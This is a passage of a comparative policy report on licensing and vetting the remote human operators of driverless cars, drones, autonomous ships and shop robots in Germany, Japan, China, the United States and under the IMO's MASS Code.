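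Vay (2025) welcomed the new ordinance because it replaces individual exemptions with a standard process. The process is still demanding. An operating company needs a KBA permit for every vehicle, although one application can cover any number of identical ones. The company must submit plans for functional safety and cybersecurity, map the operating area's speed limits, schools, level crossings and mobile network coverage, and name the available remote drivers. The authority may also require a safety driver initially. A permit for streets in Hamburg would not cover Berlin, which is a separate state.

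The company must also commission independent research into how remote driving affects road safety and the drivers, with yearly interim reports and a final report after three years. The research could provide better evidence on working conditions than the American companies have published. Companies can still use the old exemption route until the end of 2026.

Industry groups have objected to several requirements for staff. The hauliers' association DSLV complained in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf einer Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften* (2024) that freight and car-sharing companies have no driving schools and could not easily train remote drivers themselves. The final ordinance kept the training duty. Germany's carmakers want looser requirements for remote drivers, according to *Praxisgerechte Regulierung der VO zur Erprobung von Kraftfahrzeugen mit ferngelenkter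 Fahrfunktion* (2024), an entry in the parliamentary lobbying register.

Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, says that driverless vehicles' move from testing to regular operation has stalled, partly because of differences between local authorities. The technical supervisor must be on site during testing, so companies cannot use the test permit to practise supervising empty cars from a distance. Bitkom wants the government to allow remote supervision under that permit.

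Bitkom also wants a company to be able to serve as the technical supervisor, with its staff taking defined roles. This would make it easier to run a large fleet in shifts. But a company has no driving licence or penalty points for an authority to check. If Germany made this change, it would still need to check each person who can approve a manoeuvre. Otherwise, an operating company could assign unqualified people to supervise vehicles.

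### Japan's supervisor

Japan focuses on the duties of the company and its supervisor, and requires fewer personal qualifications. Since April 2023, its Road Traffic Act has let companies run vehicles without a driver if they have a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, the body that oversees the local police. The company must designate a "specified automated operation supervisor", who rides in the vehicle or works from a remote site with monitoring equipment. The supervisor does not need a driving licence, because the Act does not treat the job as driving.

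A remote supervisor must check that the monitoring equipment is working, and end the vehicle's operation immediately if it is not. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the emergency services, send a colleague to the scene and report to the police. As in Germany, the company therefore needs people near the vehicle even if the supervisor is far away. It must also train its staff in these duties.

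If the company breaks the rules, the commission can suspend its permit for up to six months or revoke it. Supervisors who neglect their duties after a crash can face criminal penalties themselves. The duties the Act lists for Japanese supervisors mostly begin once something has gone wrong, while Germany's technical supervisor has more say in how the vehicle moves. This makes it more reasonable for Japan not to require supervisors to hold a licence, but a company could give them more influence over the vehicle's route than the list suggests.

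Japan's first permitted service, in the town of Eiheiji, began in May 2023 with one remote supervisor for up to three slow electric carts. That October, a cart's detection system failed to recognise an unattended bicycle at the side of its path, and the cart touched it. The service stopped for several months. A supervisor watching three video feeds would have had little chance to intervene in time.

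### China's staffing ratio

China's Ministry of Transport regulates the number and qualifications of remote staff. Under its trial guide to autonomous transport services, issued in late 2023, a robotaxi should generally carry a safety officer. In areas the city government has approved, fully autonomous taxis can use remote safety officers instead, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. Safety officers need the professional qualification for their type of transport service, and the operating company must train them in the driving system and emergency procedures.

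This ratio would require far more staff than Waymo reported in February 2026, when it had about 43 vehicles for each assistant on duty. A fleet of 3,000 cars, all in service, would need 1,000 people on duty. Filling those positions around the clock would take about 4,200 people working 40 hours a week.

The extra staff would help in an emergency. At the rates assumed in the earlier power-cut example, 829 cars would send at most 415 requests a minute. China's ratio would require 277 officers, who could give 554 answers a minute, so no lasting queue would form.

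On an ordinary day, most of those officers would have little to do. A fixed ratio also does not account for how often the cars need help. A car that asks for help every hour needs much less staff time than one that asks every five minutes, so a limit on response times would reward companies for improving their cars. The advantage of a ratio is that an inspector can check it by counting people and vehicles.

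The ministry's guide is a trial document, not a statute, so its effect depends largely on how each city applies it. China has also been developing a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving systems. Such a standard is better suited to regulating vehicles and their equipment than to settling a remote officer's legal responsibility, which fits better in the Road Traffic Safety Law.

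That law assumes a human driver, and a 2026 draft amendment is an opportunity to change that. But a draft is weak evidence of what will become law. In 2021, the Ministry of Public Security proposed an article on automated vehicles, but the legislature left it out of that year's amendment.

### Would a qualification count in another country?

Suppose Keiko supervises driverless buses in Japan and moves to Hamburg to become a remote driver. Her experience in Japan would not count towards any of the German requirements. A Japanese driving licence lets a visitor drive a car in Hamburg, but the remote driving ordinance accepts only EU, EEA and Swiss licences. If she exchanged a Japanese licence for a German one, she would apparently still have to wait three years, because the ordinance requires her to have held the European licence for that long.

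She might qualify sooner as a technical supervisor. The 2022 ordinance lists types of engineering degree and requires a valid driving licence, but does not specify which countries they must come from. However, the authority relies on German registers to judge her reliability, and a newcomer's record there would probably be blank even if she had caused several crashes in Japan. The authority can ask for further information, and would need her Japanese records to make the check meaningful.

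The manufacturer's training is specific to the vehicle, so Keiko would have to complete it for the model she would supervise. A German supervisor who switched to another manufacturer's vehicles would have to do the same. This is reasonable because the controls and the questions differ between systems, but it means there is no general certificate for another country to recognise.

A German supervisor who moved to Japan would not need to have a licence recognised, because the job does not require one in Japan. A Japanese company would still have to designate and train the person. In China, the Ministry of Transport's guide links the job to Chinese qualifications for transport workers, so a German engineering degree would probably not be enough to supervise a robotaxi.

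Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) can already accept another EU or EEA country's approval of a driverless vehicle after confirming that the tests were equivalent. A similar procedure for remote supervisors could recognise a foreign exam on reading road scenes and handling emergencies, so that they would need testing only on local traffic law and the particular vehicle. The three countries would first have to agree on what the job is, because Germany's supervisor approves manoeuvres, Japan's responds to failures and crashes, and China's replaces a safety officer in the car.

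## Drone pilots: government vetting of the individual

The federal government vets each commercial drone pilot, whereas American robotaxi companies mostly decide for themselves whom to trust with remote assistance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tests each applicant, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks them for links to terrorism, and the FAA issues a certificate that it can later revoke. For drones that fly out of sight, the two agencies have proposed that the FAA license the company and stop certifying the person in charge of the flight, while the TSA would check that person's background more thoroughly.

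### From application to certificate

Part 107, the FAA's rule for small drones, dates from 2016. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, it covers drones of up to 55 pounds. The pilot or an observer must generally be able to see the drone, and companies that want to fly farther need a waiver.

Anyone who wants to fly a drone for paid work in the United States, such as inspecting roofs, must be at least 16 and understand English. Applicants open an account in the FAA's online application system, receive a tracking number, and pay about $175 to take an exam at an approved centre, where staff check their government photo ID. The exam has 60 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as airspace, weather and emergencies, and applicants must answer at least 42 correctly to pass.

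The centre compares Daniel's face with a document but takes no fingerprints, so the check falls short of the strictest identity proofing. An impostor with a well-forged driving licence might pass.

Daniel next submits his application, and the TSA compares his details with the government's terrorism watchlist. The FAA will not issue a certificate to anyone the TSA identifies as a security threat. If the TSA clears Daniel, the FAA gives him a temporary certificate to print and later mails him a plastic card. The card has no photograph, so he must also carry identification when he flies. He must show both to any police officer or FAA inspector who asks.

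The certificate does not expire, but passing the exam qualifies a pilot to fly for only 24 months. After that, the pilot may fly only if they have completed the FAA's free online training in the previous 24 months. Nobody supervises the training, so a friend could do it for them. The TSA, however, keeps checking certificate holders against the watchlist.

Part 107 does not require a flying test. Daniel could qualify without ever having touched a drone, so his certificate is weaker evidence of skill than passing Waymo's separate tests for each type of request. The rule compensates by limiting what he can do. He needs a waiver to fly more than one drone at a time, and he or an observer has to be able to see the drone. This means someone responsible is usually close by, so if the drone hits a window, the police can probably find Daniel nearby.

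Daniel is also personally responsible for the flight, even if he is working for a company. DRONELIFE, a drone news site, points out that this made company-wide waivers awkward, because each had to be in one person's name.

### A licence for the company

On August 7, 2025, the FAA and TSA (2025) proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that Congress had given the FAA until December 7, 2026, 16 months after the proposal, to issue a final rule. The FAA had not issued one by December 8. The White House office that reviews regulations had held the final text since July 10. The requirements below could therefore still change.

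A company would need either a permit or a certificate from the FAA. The FAA could issue permits quickly for lower-risk work, but would review a company more thoroughly before granting a certificate for larger fleets or for heavier or faster drones. *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, a white paper by the aviation lawyer Sarah Nilsson (2025), summarises the limits for each permit. For example, a delivery company with a permit could operate up to 100 drones weighing no more than 55 pounds each.

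The company would appoint an operations supervisor, who would have final authority over the safety and security of all its flights, and flight coordinators, who would oversee particular drones. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* notes that neither would need a pilot certificate. Pilot Institute, a training company, adds that the drone company, not the FAA, would judge whether a supervisor had enough training, experience or expertise.

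According to DroneXL (2025), the FAA's reason is that certification "is not consistent with the envisioned UAS [unmanned aircraft system] and operation." The FAA expects these drones to fly themselves with little or no human involvement, so a flight coordinator would mainly monitor them.

| | Part 107 | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the FAA's approval | The pilot | The company |
| Personal certificate | Required, after an exam | Not required |
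| Judge of competence | The FAA | The company |
| Security search | Terrorism watchlist | Up to watchlists, immigration status and criminal record |
| Drones per person | One, without a waiver | As many as the person can safely manage |
| Where the drone flies | Within sight, without a waiver | Beyond sight |

The change suits a company that runs hundreds of automated flights a day, where no single pilot makes most of the decisions. The company chooses the software, sets the shifts and decides how many drones each person watches, so holding it responsible for the result is reasonable.

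But a personal certificate also protects other employers and the public. If Daniel flies recklessly under Part 107, the FAA can revoke his certificate, and he can't lawfully fly for anyone else. If he is a careless flight coordinator under Part 108, his employer can dismiss him, but he has no certificate for the FAA to revoke. Another company might hire him without learning why he left. The TSA's search would not reveal his carelessness either, because it is neither a crime nor a link to terrorism.

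### Who would need a security assessment

The proposal would require "covered persons" to undergo what it calls "up to" a Level 3 security threat assessment. The trade publication Commercial UAV News quotes the definition, which covers anyone who:

- performs the functions of an operations supervisor
- performs the functions of a flight coordinator
- has unescorted access to the drone system
- has unescorted access to cargo loaded for transport on it
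- has unescorted access to its control or flight path

The definition is based on functions and access instead of job titles, so a company could not avoid the assessment by renaming its flight coordinators "fleet advisers". The BUILD America 250 Act's list of three jobs might leave that loophole open for truck companies.

The word "unescorted" suits physical access better than computer access. At an airport, a vetted employee can walk beside a visitor. But a software engineer in another city may be able to change the control program for every drone in the fleet without entering the building. That engineer presumably has access to the drones' control, but the final rule should make this explicit and define what it means to escort someone over a network.

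The law firm briefing *Securing the Skies* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) notes that the proposal does not define the levels. Based on a Homeland Security document about transport workers, the firm infers that Level 1 probably searches government watchlists, Level 2 adds immigration status, and Level 3 adds criminal history. Another proposal, TSA's *Vetting of Certain Surface Transportation Employees*, would require Level 2 for railway and public transport staff in security-sensitive jobs, so somebody who loads parcels onto a drone might face a fuller search than a railway worker.

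Level 3 applicants would most likely visit a TSA enrolment centre with their identity documents. The TSA sends their fingerprints to the FBI, which looks for criminal records, and to a Homeland Security office that keeps separate biometric records. The watchlist search continues after the first clearance, so the TSA can act if a worker's name appears later.

Fingerprints are an important improvement on Part 107's check. If Carla applied for a Part 107 certificate with Elena's stolen documents, the TSA would search for Elena. At Level 3, it would also search for Carla's fingerprints. If American police had ever arrested Carla, her record should appear under her own name. The fingerprint search would find nothing if no agency had taken her prints before. It would also fail if a paid helper enrolled in her place, as the FBI says some Americans have done for North Korean workers.

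A person could fail the vetting because of a watchlist entry, unlawful immigration status or certain convictions. Each Level 3 programme has its own list of disqualifying crimes. For port workers, the TSA permanently excludes people convicted of crimes such as espionage or murder. Other crimes, including bribery and identity fraud, generally disqualify an applicant for seven years after conviction or five years after release from prison. A similar list would suit flight coordinators, since bribery and false identities defeated other employers' checks. Anyone the TSA rejected could seek redress from the agency.

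The list of covered persons omits a company's owners, and the agencies asked the public whether to add them. Adding them would make it harder to use a front company, like the shell companies in the New Jersey case, because a check of staff alone may miss the person who controls the business.

### Premises, computers and fleets

The proposal would require companies to have policies that prevent unauthorised access to their drone systems, networks and facilities, and to prepare for cyberattacks. Manufacturers would have to protect drones against deliberate electronic interference. These duties specify results, so a company could choose between hardware keys and one-time codes for its logins, for example. Security could therefore improve without a new regulation, but inspectors would find it harder to decide whether a company has done enough.

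Delivery companies would also need both FAA approval and a TSA-approved security programme before they could start flying. The programme could include a named security coordinator, cargo screening and measures to keep unescorted people away from the drones.

The public may never see the detailed requirements. Ryan's *TSA Plans Closed-Door BVLOS Security Sessions* (2026) reports that the TSA plans to develop model programmes with industry after the final rules appear, in meetings that cover restricted security information. Participants will need the TSA's approval and must sign non-disclosure agreements. Secrecy makes sense for details that would help an attacker, such as the weak points of a screening method, but it will also make it hard for outsiders to judge whether the programmes are strict.

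The proposal sets no fixed number of drones per flight coordinator. According to Nilsson's summary, a company may not assign a coordinator more drones than they can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. Including emergencies is useful, given Waymo's trouble during the San Francisco power cut.

For example, suppose a storm forces a coordinator to choose a landing place for every drone. Each choice takes 30 seconds, and the batteries will last another eight minutes. The coordinator can handle:

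(8 × 60) ÷ 30 = 16 drones

A company that assigned 40 drones to one person would be relying on most of them to land safely by themselves. It could reasonably do that if it had tested them in storms. The standard therefore allows the number of drones per person to rise as drones improve, unlike China's fixed ratio for robotaxis. However, an inspector needs to study the drones' performance to enforce the standard.

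### Where a flight coordinator could work

Under the proposal, each company would need a principal base of operations in the United States and a physical address where the FAA could contact it. This would give the FAA premises and managers within its reach. However, the requirement applies to the company, so one based in Ohio could still have staff elsewhere.

The security assessment might restrict foreign staff more than the base requirement does. The TSA checks that anyone who is not an American citizen is in the country lawfully. A Filipino coordinator who worked in Manila and had never lived in the United States would have no immigration status to check, and would probably have to travel to enrol. An American citizen could enrol during a visit home and return to Manila. If the agencies want coordinators to work in the United States, they should require it directly, because the immigration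 check was not designed for that purpose and would not stop an American from working in Manila.

The FAA already takes the direct approach with airline dispatchers, whom Senator Markey compared to remote assistants. FAA's *Prohibition of Remote Dispatching* (2026) proposes requiring dispatchers to work in designated centres, except when an emergency makes a centre unusable. Congress ordered that rule in the same 2024 law that set the deadline for Part 108.

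Foreign citizens can hold a remote pilot certificate under Part 107, but since 2025 a holder with no U.S. address has had to name an agent in the United States who can receive legal documents from the FAA. Einride suggested a similar arrangement for remote driving in Britain.

### Objections from the industry

The proposal had 1,025,014 comments in the official record by January 2026. Many were probably copies of form letters, so the total is a poor guide to how many separate objections the agencies have to consider.

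Liz Forro of the Commercial Drone Alliance, an industry group, told Commercial UAV News that the proposed vetting did not convince her that the TSA understood how drone deliveries work. She also complained that the TSA had little contact with the industry before proposing it. AUVSI, the trade association for unmanned vehicles, wants requirements proportionate to risk and a clear route for companies that already hold waivers. Its *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* calls the existing system of waivers a "patchwork" that has made it hard to expand.

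Crowell & Moring give the TSA's estimate of the cost as $244 and an hour and a half per person. For 300 flight coordinators, that would come to $73,200 and 450 hours, which is small beside their wages. The cargo category could cost far more. If 20 employees at each of 1,000 restaurants had unescorted access to drone deliveries, the fees would be:

1,000 × 20 × $244 = $4.88 million

Restaurant staff also change jobs often, so the company would have to keep paying to vet replacements. It could cut this cost by having a few vetted employees seal and load the orders. The final rule needs to settle questions such as whether the cook who packed the food would then still count as having access to the cargo.

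For flight coordinators, delays in TSA clearance could matter more than the fee. A company cannot safely replace a sick or dismissed coordinator with somebody the TSA has not cleared, so it would need spare vetted staff. Delays would also encourage companies to assign more drones to their existing coordinators, at least until the TSA finished vetting new ones.

AOPA, which represents private pilots, objected mainly to the proposal sometimes giving drones priority over aircraft that do not broadcast their position, rather than to the vetting. The FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026, but only for questions about the devices that broadcast position, so critics of the vetting could not comment on it again. Agencies normally reply to comments when they publish a final rule, so the industry was still waiting in December for answers on cost, delay and foreign staff.

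### Why the government can vet people this way

The TSA can search the terrorism watchlist and check an applicant's fingerprints against Homeland Security's records. A private employer can do neither, so a robotaxi company that wanted an equivalent check on its remote assistants would need the government to do it.

The FAA also regulates aviation for the whole country, so if it refuses Daniel a certificate in Ohio, he can't apply to a more lenient regulator in Nevada. Remote assistants for cars come under state rules where any exist, so someone California would exclude may be able to do the same job in another state.

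A central database makes these powers much more useful. The FAA's registry lists everyone who holds a pilot certificate, so the TSA can check a new watchlist entry against all of them. An employer can also look up Daniel's name to confirm that he holds a certificate, but can't use the registry to prove that the man at the interview is Daniel. California has no comparable public register of remote assistants, and each company keeps its own list.

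Part 108 could weaken this system because flight coordinators would not hold certificates. The TSA would still need a record of the people it had cleared, and it could let them keep their clearance when they changed employers, which would save fees and shorten delays. The agencies could also let companies report coordinators they had dismissed for serious safety failures, and give those coordinators a right of appeal. Together, these measures would restore much of what a personal licence provides, apart from the exam.

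### People who have lived abroad

American records are much less informative about people who have spent most of their lives elsewhere, because the FBI's fingerprint search mainly finds arrests and convictions in the United States. For example, the search may find nothing on an applicant who has spent 30 years of adult life in Ohio and nothing on one who arrived in the country two years ago. The TSA may record both as clear, although the second result covers only two years of the applicant's adult life.

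The gap depends on where people have lived, not on their nationality, so it would also exist for an American who had spent 20 years in Dubai. Watchlists help a little because they include information from other governments, but they are meant to identify suspected terrorists, not people convicted of fraud or drunk driving.

The TSA's rules for port workers allow it to consider foreign convictions and long prison sentences abroad, but it first has to learn about them, and applicants have an obvious reason not to mention them. The European Union addresses this more directly by requiring background checks for airport staff to cover criminal records in every country where the person has lived during at least the previous five years, as well as gaps in education and employment.

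A similar requirement would help in vetting flight coordinators and remote assistants. For someone who has always lived in Manila, a clearance from the Philippine National Bureau of Investigation would reveal far more than an FBI search. American authorities would need a way to confirm with the bureau that the clearance was genuine, since a bribed or dishonest vendor could supply a forgery.

Some applicants could not meet the requirement through no fault of their own. Refugees may be unable to ask the government they fled for a police certificate, and some countries keep poor records or take months to reply. Rejecting them all would exclude many who pose no danger. A company could instead start them on work that cannot affect a machine's movement, and require a second person to confirm their answers when they move to more dangerous work.

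## Ships controlled from shore in another country

Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship flying the Liberian flag is approaching Rotterdam. Its Greek owner has hired a vendor in Manila to operate it, and the ship's master, Captain Reyes, is on duty there. Many shipping companies already register a ship in one country, recruit its crew in another and trade between several more. Moving the master ashore would add one more country to the arrangement.

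The ship suddenly turns towards a ferry, and Dutch officials suspect that Reyes is drunk. Liberia, the flag state, where the ship is registered, must ensure that it has a competent master. The Netherlands can detain the ship in port. But neither country's police can enter the control centre in Manila and demand a breath test without Philippine consent. A similar problem led Britain's Law Commission to recommend a ban on driving road vehicles from abroad. Shipping regulators instead allow foreign control centres and inspect them.

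### A voluntary code

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) in May 2026, and it took effect on July 1. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* calls it the first global framework for such ships. The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), and can apply even with a crew on board.

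The code is voluntary, and its provisions use "should" instead of "must". Liberia could require ships flying its flag to comply, while another flag state could ignore the code. Liberia's approval of a ship does not oblige the Netherlands to admit it. The resolution adopting the code urges governments to help these ships operate, but only if they are satisfied that the ships comply with the code and with any extra safety measures needed in their own waters.

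IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) sets out the timetable for a binding version of the voluntary code. A meeting in December 2026 was due to plan an "experience-building phase", in which governments report how the voluntary code works in practice. IMO intends to develop the binding code in 2028 and adopt it by July 1, 2030, with entry into force on January 1, 2032.

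That timetable may be optimistic. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that several delegations thought it unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group kept the 2030 target for adoption but accepted that IMO might have to revisit it. In May, the group also ran out of time to discuss how the experience-building phase should work. Few ships operate without a crew so far, so a later date would at least give regulators more evidence.

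### Who certifies the ship, the centre and the vendor

The code gives most of the approval work to the flag state, which can delegate surveys to a recognised organisation. This is usually a classification society, a private body that inspects ships against technical standards.

| Document | What it covers | Who issues or approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Ship safety certificate | The ship, its automated functions and its connection to each centre | Flag state or recognised organisation |
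| Remote operations centre certificate | One centre's ability to operate one ship | Flag state or recognised organisation |
| Minimum safe manning document | The staff needed for one ship, with separate documents for the ship and the centre | Flag state |
| Safety management certificates | A vendor that manages centres, and each of its centres | Modelled on existing certificates for shipping companies, which the flag state or its delegate issues |
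| Seafarer's certificate | One person's maritime qualifications | A national maritime authority |

A surveyor has to inspect the whole centre and test it with the ship before the flag state issues a full certificate, and annual surveys follow. The vendor in Manila can also hold safety management certificates in its own name, so Liberia could sanction the vendor directly by withdrawing them. California's rules for driverless cars don't provide for routine inspections of the centre or sanctions on the vendor.

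The centre can be in any country. It needs a "suitable location" with protection against unauthorised access, reliable communications, tamper-proof data storage and enough qualified staff. The code sets no ratio of remote operators to ships. If a centre operates several ships, each ship's flag state must approve the centre's plan for sharing watches and other tasks among its staff. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a new review.

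Several flag states may depend on the same centre, and the code does little to make them share information about it. Suppose Liberia withdraws the Manila centre's certificate for one ship because the vendor falsified training records. Under the code, Liberia should then review the other certificates it has issued for that centre, but this provision does not require it to warn Panama, whose ships the same staff may be operating.

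### One master at a time

Under the code, every autonomous ship needs a human master who is responsible for it and can intervene when necessary. The master may work from the centre if the ship is empty. Several people can serve as master during one voyage, but only one at a time.

Shipping officials disagreed about how much of the job a master could do from shore. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records one delegation's view that existing safety rules implied that the master must be on board. Others worried about masters changing frequently at a centre on shore, although ferries already change masters frequently. The group agreed that masters can delegate some tasks but not their overriding authority.

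The code does not expressly prevent one person from being master of several ships, but it requires that the master and dedicated staff be able to take control of a ship during an emergency. If two of Reyes's ships caught fire at once, Reyes could hardly take control of both, so a flag state should consider simultaneous emergencies when it approves the centre's staffing.

Under the code, the master must be on board if anyone else is. That makes sense for a planned voyage with a crew, but an empty ship that rescues sailors in mid-ocean cannot comply. Another chapter provides for rescued people to communicate with the centre, so the drafters evidently did not mean the ship to refuse them. The binding version should state an exception for rescued people.

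### Seafarers' certificates for people ashore

The main international treaty on seafarers' qualifications is the 1978 STCW Convention, which sets standards for training, certification and watchkeeping. It applies to people serving on board seagoing ships and does not yet clearly cover someone who does the same work from an office.

The code partly fills this gap. Under it, remote operators should have qualifications at least equal to those the convention requires for their tasks. They also need training in remote operations and in the particular ship and centre. A flag state "may" apply the convention's training and watchkeeping standards to jobs at the centre, and may treat the centre as a place directly associated with the ship's bridge. According to IMO, one delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience of these centres to decide whether they should count as part of a bridge,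 but the working group kept the provision.

No international certificate for remote operators exists. The IMO plans to introduce one in three steps, starting with the general provisions already in the code, followed by guidance during the experience-building phase and mandatory standards later. Until then, Liberia might accept a short course in remote operation that another flag state would reject.

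Shipping still has an advantage over road transport because the convention includes a system for recognising foreign qualifications. The Philippines can certify Reyes, and Liberia can endorse that certificate for service on Liberian ships once it has confirmed that Philippine training meets the standard. Governments must also help one another verify certificates. A German regulator assessing a remote driver with a Japanese licence has no comparable system.

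Time at the centre may also help Reyes stay qualified. Officers have to renew their certificates periodically, often by showing recent service at sea, and the code lets a flag state count remote work instead. This is reasonable for an officer who stays ashore, but less reassuring if Reyes returns to a crewed ship after five years of remote work, since handling a ship in heavy weather is a different skill.

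The code's provisions on remote operators make them subject to the existing international security code for ships and ports, including its drills and security plans. The provisions do not specify a criminal-record check or a method of proving identity, so a vendor could follow them all and still hire someone who was using another officer's name and certificate.

### Handovers and lost connections

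A company might run a ship from Manila during the Philippine day and from a second centre in Norway at night. The ship's official record must list both centres, and adding a new one requires another survey of the ship. At the change of shift, the centres synchronise their information. The incoming master then needs enough time to understand the situation and become familiar with the ship, though the code sets no minimum. Control must never be available in two places at once, and displays at the centre and on the ship must show who has control.

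These precautions are meant to prevent confusion over who is steering. If the Norwegian master thought the operator in Manila was still steering, and the operator thought the master had taken over, nobody would be avoiding other ships. Robotaxi companies mostly avoid this danger by sending assistants separate questions.

The connection has to keep its full capacity after any single failure. If it still becomes too poor for safe operation, the ship should enter a "fallback state", a planned response similar to a car's minimal risk condition. A large cargo ship can take more than a kilometre to stop, and travels a long way if it simply continues. At 15 knots, a ship that loses contact for ten minutes covers:

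15 × 1.852 km × (10 ÷ 60) = 4.6 km

The same response may not suit the whole voyage. The ship could anchor in shallow water, but in the deep ocean it might have to hold its position or continue slowly. It also has to keep avoiding collisions, because the code gives autonomous ships no priority over others. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship should therefore have more than one independent fallback available at any time.

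IMO's code also calls for early detection of a security breach at the centre and a separate mechanism that can cut the centre's communications and control. Once the centre is cut off, the ship enters a fallback state or a second centre takes over. The first centre can reconnect only after somebody has confirmed that it is secure. Commands must come from authenticated sources, and the ship's security plan must state where control will go.

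This arrangement would help if a hostile government occupied the Manila centre, as long as someone outside the building could operate the cut-off. It would do little against a bribed master, who could give dangerous orders without any security breach. The cut-off also needs strong protection, since an attacker who triggered it could strand every ship the centre was operating. More detailed rules may follow. The May meeting also approved a road map for a voluntary maritime cybersecurity code, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026).

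### Four ships and two centres in Japan

The second stage of Japan's MEGURI 2040 project tested this kind of operation with four ships and two remote operations centres. It aims to prepare the technology, regulation and working practices for commercial service. IMO notes the trials in its May report but does not say who certified the ships, the centres or their staff.

Under the new code, if four cargo ships flew the Japanese flag and either of two shore control centres could operate any of them, Japan or a recognised organisation would issue four ship certificates and eight centre certificates, one for each pairing of ship and centre. Japan would also approve 12 manning documents, four for the ships and eight for the centres. Each remote operator would need a seafarer's qualification.

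Because the ships and centres were all under Japanese authority, one government could inspect everything and prosecute anyone who broke the law. If the four ships flew four different flags, each centre would need certificates from four governments, at least three of which would have no police powers in the country where the centre was located.

### A centre on another state's territory

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a flag state to exercise effective jurisdiction and control over its ships. The state must also assume jurisdiction over each ship's master, officers and crew. On a conventional ship, those people and most of the evidence are on board. Halog and Margat, in *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres*, argue that a flag state can meet this duty for an uncrewed ship only if its jurisdiction also extends to the remote operation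 centre.

Liberia can make rules for Reyes as the master of a Liberian ship, wherever Reyes is, but it needs Philippine consent to enforce them in Manila. One delegation in the 2024 working group stressed that a centre, unlike a ship, cannot count as an extension of the flag state's territory. Treating the centre as part of the bridge for watchkeeping can determine how long Reyes may work without rest, but it does not give Liberian police the right to enter the centre.

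Some delegations wanted arrangements between the flag state and the country that hosts the centre. IMO's Legal Committee had found no specific legal obstacle to certifying foreign centres, and expected governments to make such arrangements once cases arose. The working group saw no need to discuss the matter further. Waiting is risky, because the first serious case may be a collision, and investigators would then have to negotiate access while memories faded. The code requires ships and centres to keep operating data for at least 30 days, which could be too short if the negotiations were slow.

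### Inspection, agreements and control in port

The Legal Committee supported using the International Safety Management Code as a model for certifying centres. Under that code, auditors already visit shipping companies' shore offices, including those outside the flag state. A company that refuses an audit can lose the certificate it needs to operate, so the auditors do not need police powers. The threat of losing a certificate would probably also persuade the vendor in Manila to admit a surveyor, and Liberia could send one from a classification society with a local office.

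Delegated inspection works well for equipment, training records and staffing plans. But the companies being inspected usually pay the classification society, which gives it a commercial reason to be lenient. Delegated inspection also can't help much on the night of the near-collision, because Reyes might be sober by the time Liberia threatened to withdraw a certificate.

An agreement between Liberia and the Philippines could address that problem by letting Philippine police test a master at Liberia's request. It could also settle who prosecutes, how investigators obtain recordings, and when each government must warn the other about a failed inspection. But ten flag states and six host countries would need 60 such agreements to cover every combination, so a shared text in the binding code would be far more practical. Until that text exists, a flag state could refuse to certify centres in countries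 that offer no help.

The Netherlands has a simpler power, because the ship has to enter its port. Inspectors there can detain an unsafe foreign ship even if they cannot reach its master. If nobody is on board, however, they need another way to check the crew's qualifications and the ship's records. China proposed that ships' arrival documents include basic information about the centre and its remote operators, and asked IMO to decide how port inspectors should get access to records held there. According to IMO, the working group referred both proposals to other committees after one delegation objected to supplying more data about a centre than safe operation required.

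## Robots in shops, streets and homes operated from a distance

People in Manila look after robots that restock drinks in Japanese convenience shops. They need no licence because none exists for the job, whereas Captain Reyes would need a seafarer's certificate to run a cargo ship from the same city. There is also no licence for the pilots who guide delivery robots along pavements, or for the staff who can control NEO, a household robot, inside its owner's home. These machines are much less likely than a car to kill someone, but a household robot, unlike a car, lets a stranger see and touch things inside a home.

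### Drinks in Japan, operators in Manila

TX GHOST is a robot that restocks a shop's drinks shelves from the refrigerated space behind them, putting out up to about 1,800 bottles and cans a day. Its maker, the Tokyo company Telexistence (2026), says the robot does most of this by itself. The company's operators take over remotely when something unexpected happens, such as a drink falling over inside the shelf. Each intervention produces training data, so Telexistence expects the robots to need less help over time.

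FamilyMart, a Japanese convenience chain, will introduce drink-restocking robots in shops nationwide that want them from January 2027, according to J-CAST ニュース's *ファミマで革新「作業時間を約7割削減」 飲料補充AIロボットいよいよ本格導入へ...全国の希望店舗で* (2026). Earlier versions already work in Tokyo. Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines* quotes a report by the news site Rest of World, which found about 60 people in a Manila office monitoring robots around the clock in more than 300 shops. When a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to pick it up.

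The robots falter about 4% of the time, and each operator looks after up to 50 of them, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*, a summary of the same report. An earlier post by the chipmaker NVIDIA put the failure rate below 2%. If the 4% refers to drinks, 50 robots working at full capacity would need help this many times a day:

50 × 1,800 × 0.04 = 3,600

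That is one request every 24 seconds, which would be very hard for one person to keep up with. The robots probably move far fewer drinks than the maximum, or the 4% measures something else, such as working time.

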